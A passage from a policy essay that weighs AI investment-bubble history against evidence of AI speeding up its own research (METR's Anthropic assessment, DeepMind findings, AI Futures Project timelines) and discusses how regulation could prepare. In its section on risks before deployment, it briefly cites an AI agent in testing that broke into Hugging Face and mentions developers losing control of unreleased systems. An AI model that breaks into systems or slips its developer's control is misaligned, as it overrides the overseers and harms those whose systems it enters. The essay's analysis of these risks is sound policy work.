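AI's funding is also unusual. Young railway companies borrowed from the public, while some of the richest companies in history are paying for most of the data centres. A company with large profits can lose money on AI for years without going bankrupt. But Thompson notes that AI is taking a growing share of these companies' cash, particularly at Meta, and Warren and Gildea list outside money, much of it debt, among the traits AI shares with past busts. According to Creative Strategies, building can continue even if share prices fall a long way, and only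 a sudden stop in funding would delay the technology for years.

Government involvement is weaker evidence that AI departs from the pattern. In late 2025 the US Department of Energy announced nine new supercomputers, funded jointly with companies, including one at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia chips (Georgetown University's CSET, 2025). This looks like an exception because Perez expects the state to stand back during installation. But private companies pay for the great majority of AI spending, and the US government also ran the internet before handing it to the private sector in the 1990s.

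### AI that speeds up AI research

None of the technologies in Perez's five surges designed its successor. If AI does so through recursive self-improvement, a process that took decades might take years, and the intervals from railways and cars would be of little use for predicting dates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and warns that full self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

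The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and said it would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

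Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR also found that progress was only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may be ahead of its rivals, or its earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities.

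Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. (Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives about the same number, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.) They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

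They reached these dates in several ways. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their staff gave mid-2028. Their own model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

Google DeepMind's evidence suggests the opposite. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) adds that AI completed 91.3% of code changes at DeepMind, but that only 11.9% of finished contributions needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the rest, people still set directions, corrected mistakes or rewrote important parts.

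A month later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may be consistent with the October finding, because AI can contribute a great deal to each new model while the overall rate stays the same if further gains are also getting harder.

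Huxiu explains one limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. The parts of a process that cannot go faster limit how fast the whole can go. If AI made all coding and analysis instantaneous, but a third of the original time still went on waiting for training runs, the whole process could go at most three times as fast. Training a large model takes months, and building a data centre takes years. However, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as showing no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far.

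The AI Futures Project's record suggests taking its dates seriously without relying on them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace their 2025 scenario predicted, and later raised that to 75%. The dates also change a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and their model at the time gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they accepted three months later.

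METR's findings at Anthropic and DeepMind's findings about itself may both be correct, since the companies and the measures differ. Together they make a moderate speed-up at one leading developer likely. It is still unknown whether the speed-up will compound, as the 2027 forecast requires.

### Whether a window after the crash would come too late

If the AI Futures Project is right, the turning points predicted by Perez's intervals would come too late to help supporters of AI safety regulation. Counting from 2012, the earliest turning point is 2030, three years after the forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher. Counting from 2022, the earliest is 2040, thirteen years after that date. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that even if progress continued at 65% of the pace in their scenario, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

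Whether regulation would come too late depends more on how the danger arises than on the exact year. Road deaths grew with the number of cars and miles driven, so a law passed in 1966 still saved many people even though it came decades late. Some AI harms also grow with use. The total damage from a chatbot's bad medical advice depends on how many people use it, so a rule that arrives during wide deployment can prevent most of it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most AI risks to be of this type, which is why they can accept gradual regulation.

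Other dangers can arise before AI is widely used. Criminals could steal a single copy of a model that helps design a pathogen, or a developer could lose control of a system it had never released. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was still in testing. A superhuman AI researcher would do its first work inside the company that built it, where a deployment rule would not apply. A law passed when AI is widely deployed would come after the period of greatest risk from these dangers.

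A crash could also come early enough to help. Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync* imagines a technology that matures in 2032 and spreads widely in 2038, while investors need to see profits by 2028. Investors might sell before the technology proves itself, even if the optimists turn out to be right. Such a crash would give legislators four years before the most capable systems arrived, and it might delay those systems further by cutting off money for data centres. However, a 2028 crash doesn't fit Perez's intervals, whether the surge began in 2012 or 2022.

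A 2026 Huxiu post, *让它崩* ("Let it crash"), goes furthest in welcoming a crash. It argues that money drowns out discussion of AI governance during a boom, that only a severe crash can break the hold of established interests, and that a mild slowdown would strengthen them. The history of safety law gives this little support, since legislators mostly acted after accidents or long campaigns. But the post's advice to develop ideas before the crash is sound even if no crash comes.

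### Preparing without a forecast

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments can prepare without deciding which forecast is right. It recommends avoiding strict rules for now but spending heavily on the staff, information and legal powers a government would need if strict rules became necessary. The argument depends on AI possibly transforming society within ten years, and on institutions taking years to build. If both are true, a government that waits for certainty will start too late.

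They first propose that developers publish their safety policies and give more sensitive details privately to a federal agency, with independent auditors later checking both. As an example of how small the burden can be, they estimate that a rule the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want the law to protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law.

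METR's experience at Anthropic supports this part of the argument. A few companies hold the best evidence on whether AI is accelerating its own development, and in METR's case Anthropic decided how much of it the public could see. Legislators who want to know whether they have one year or twenty would need a legal right to see that evidence.

Winter and Bullock also recommend laws that can adapt. SB 1047 set a $100 million threshold for training costs. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, California would have needed a new statute to change the threshold, while a regulator with power over the definition could have updated it much sooner.

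Another way to adapt is an "if-then" rule, which takes effect only when a specified event occurs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to this on 30 November 2026. According to Huxiu, he asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a breakthrough model before using it to develop the next one. The rule would apply once such a model existed, whether in 2027 or 2040.

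Someone still has to decide when the event has occurred, and the first test was not encouraging. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress runs at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, concluded from the same evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it. A law with a similar trigger would need an official to decide whether it had been met.

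Winter and Bullock argue that preparing a policy with a 95% chance of being useless is still worth the money if the remaining 5% could improve the outcome of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. The argument is persuasive about money but less so about political effort, which they would also commit almost without limit. Congress passes few AI bills, and a modest one could use up the attention that a stronger one needed. Their view of what is feasible also became outdated quickly. In April they wrote that a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and in November Texas elected a governor who had campaigned for one.

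An agency can also fail because it has too little to do, as Britain's railway commissioners of 1846 did. An AI regulator would be easier to justify if it had incident reports to investigate, models to test and audits to check.
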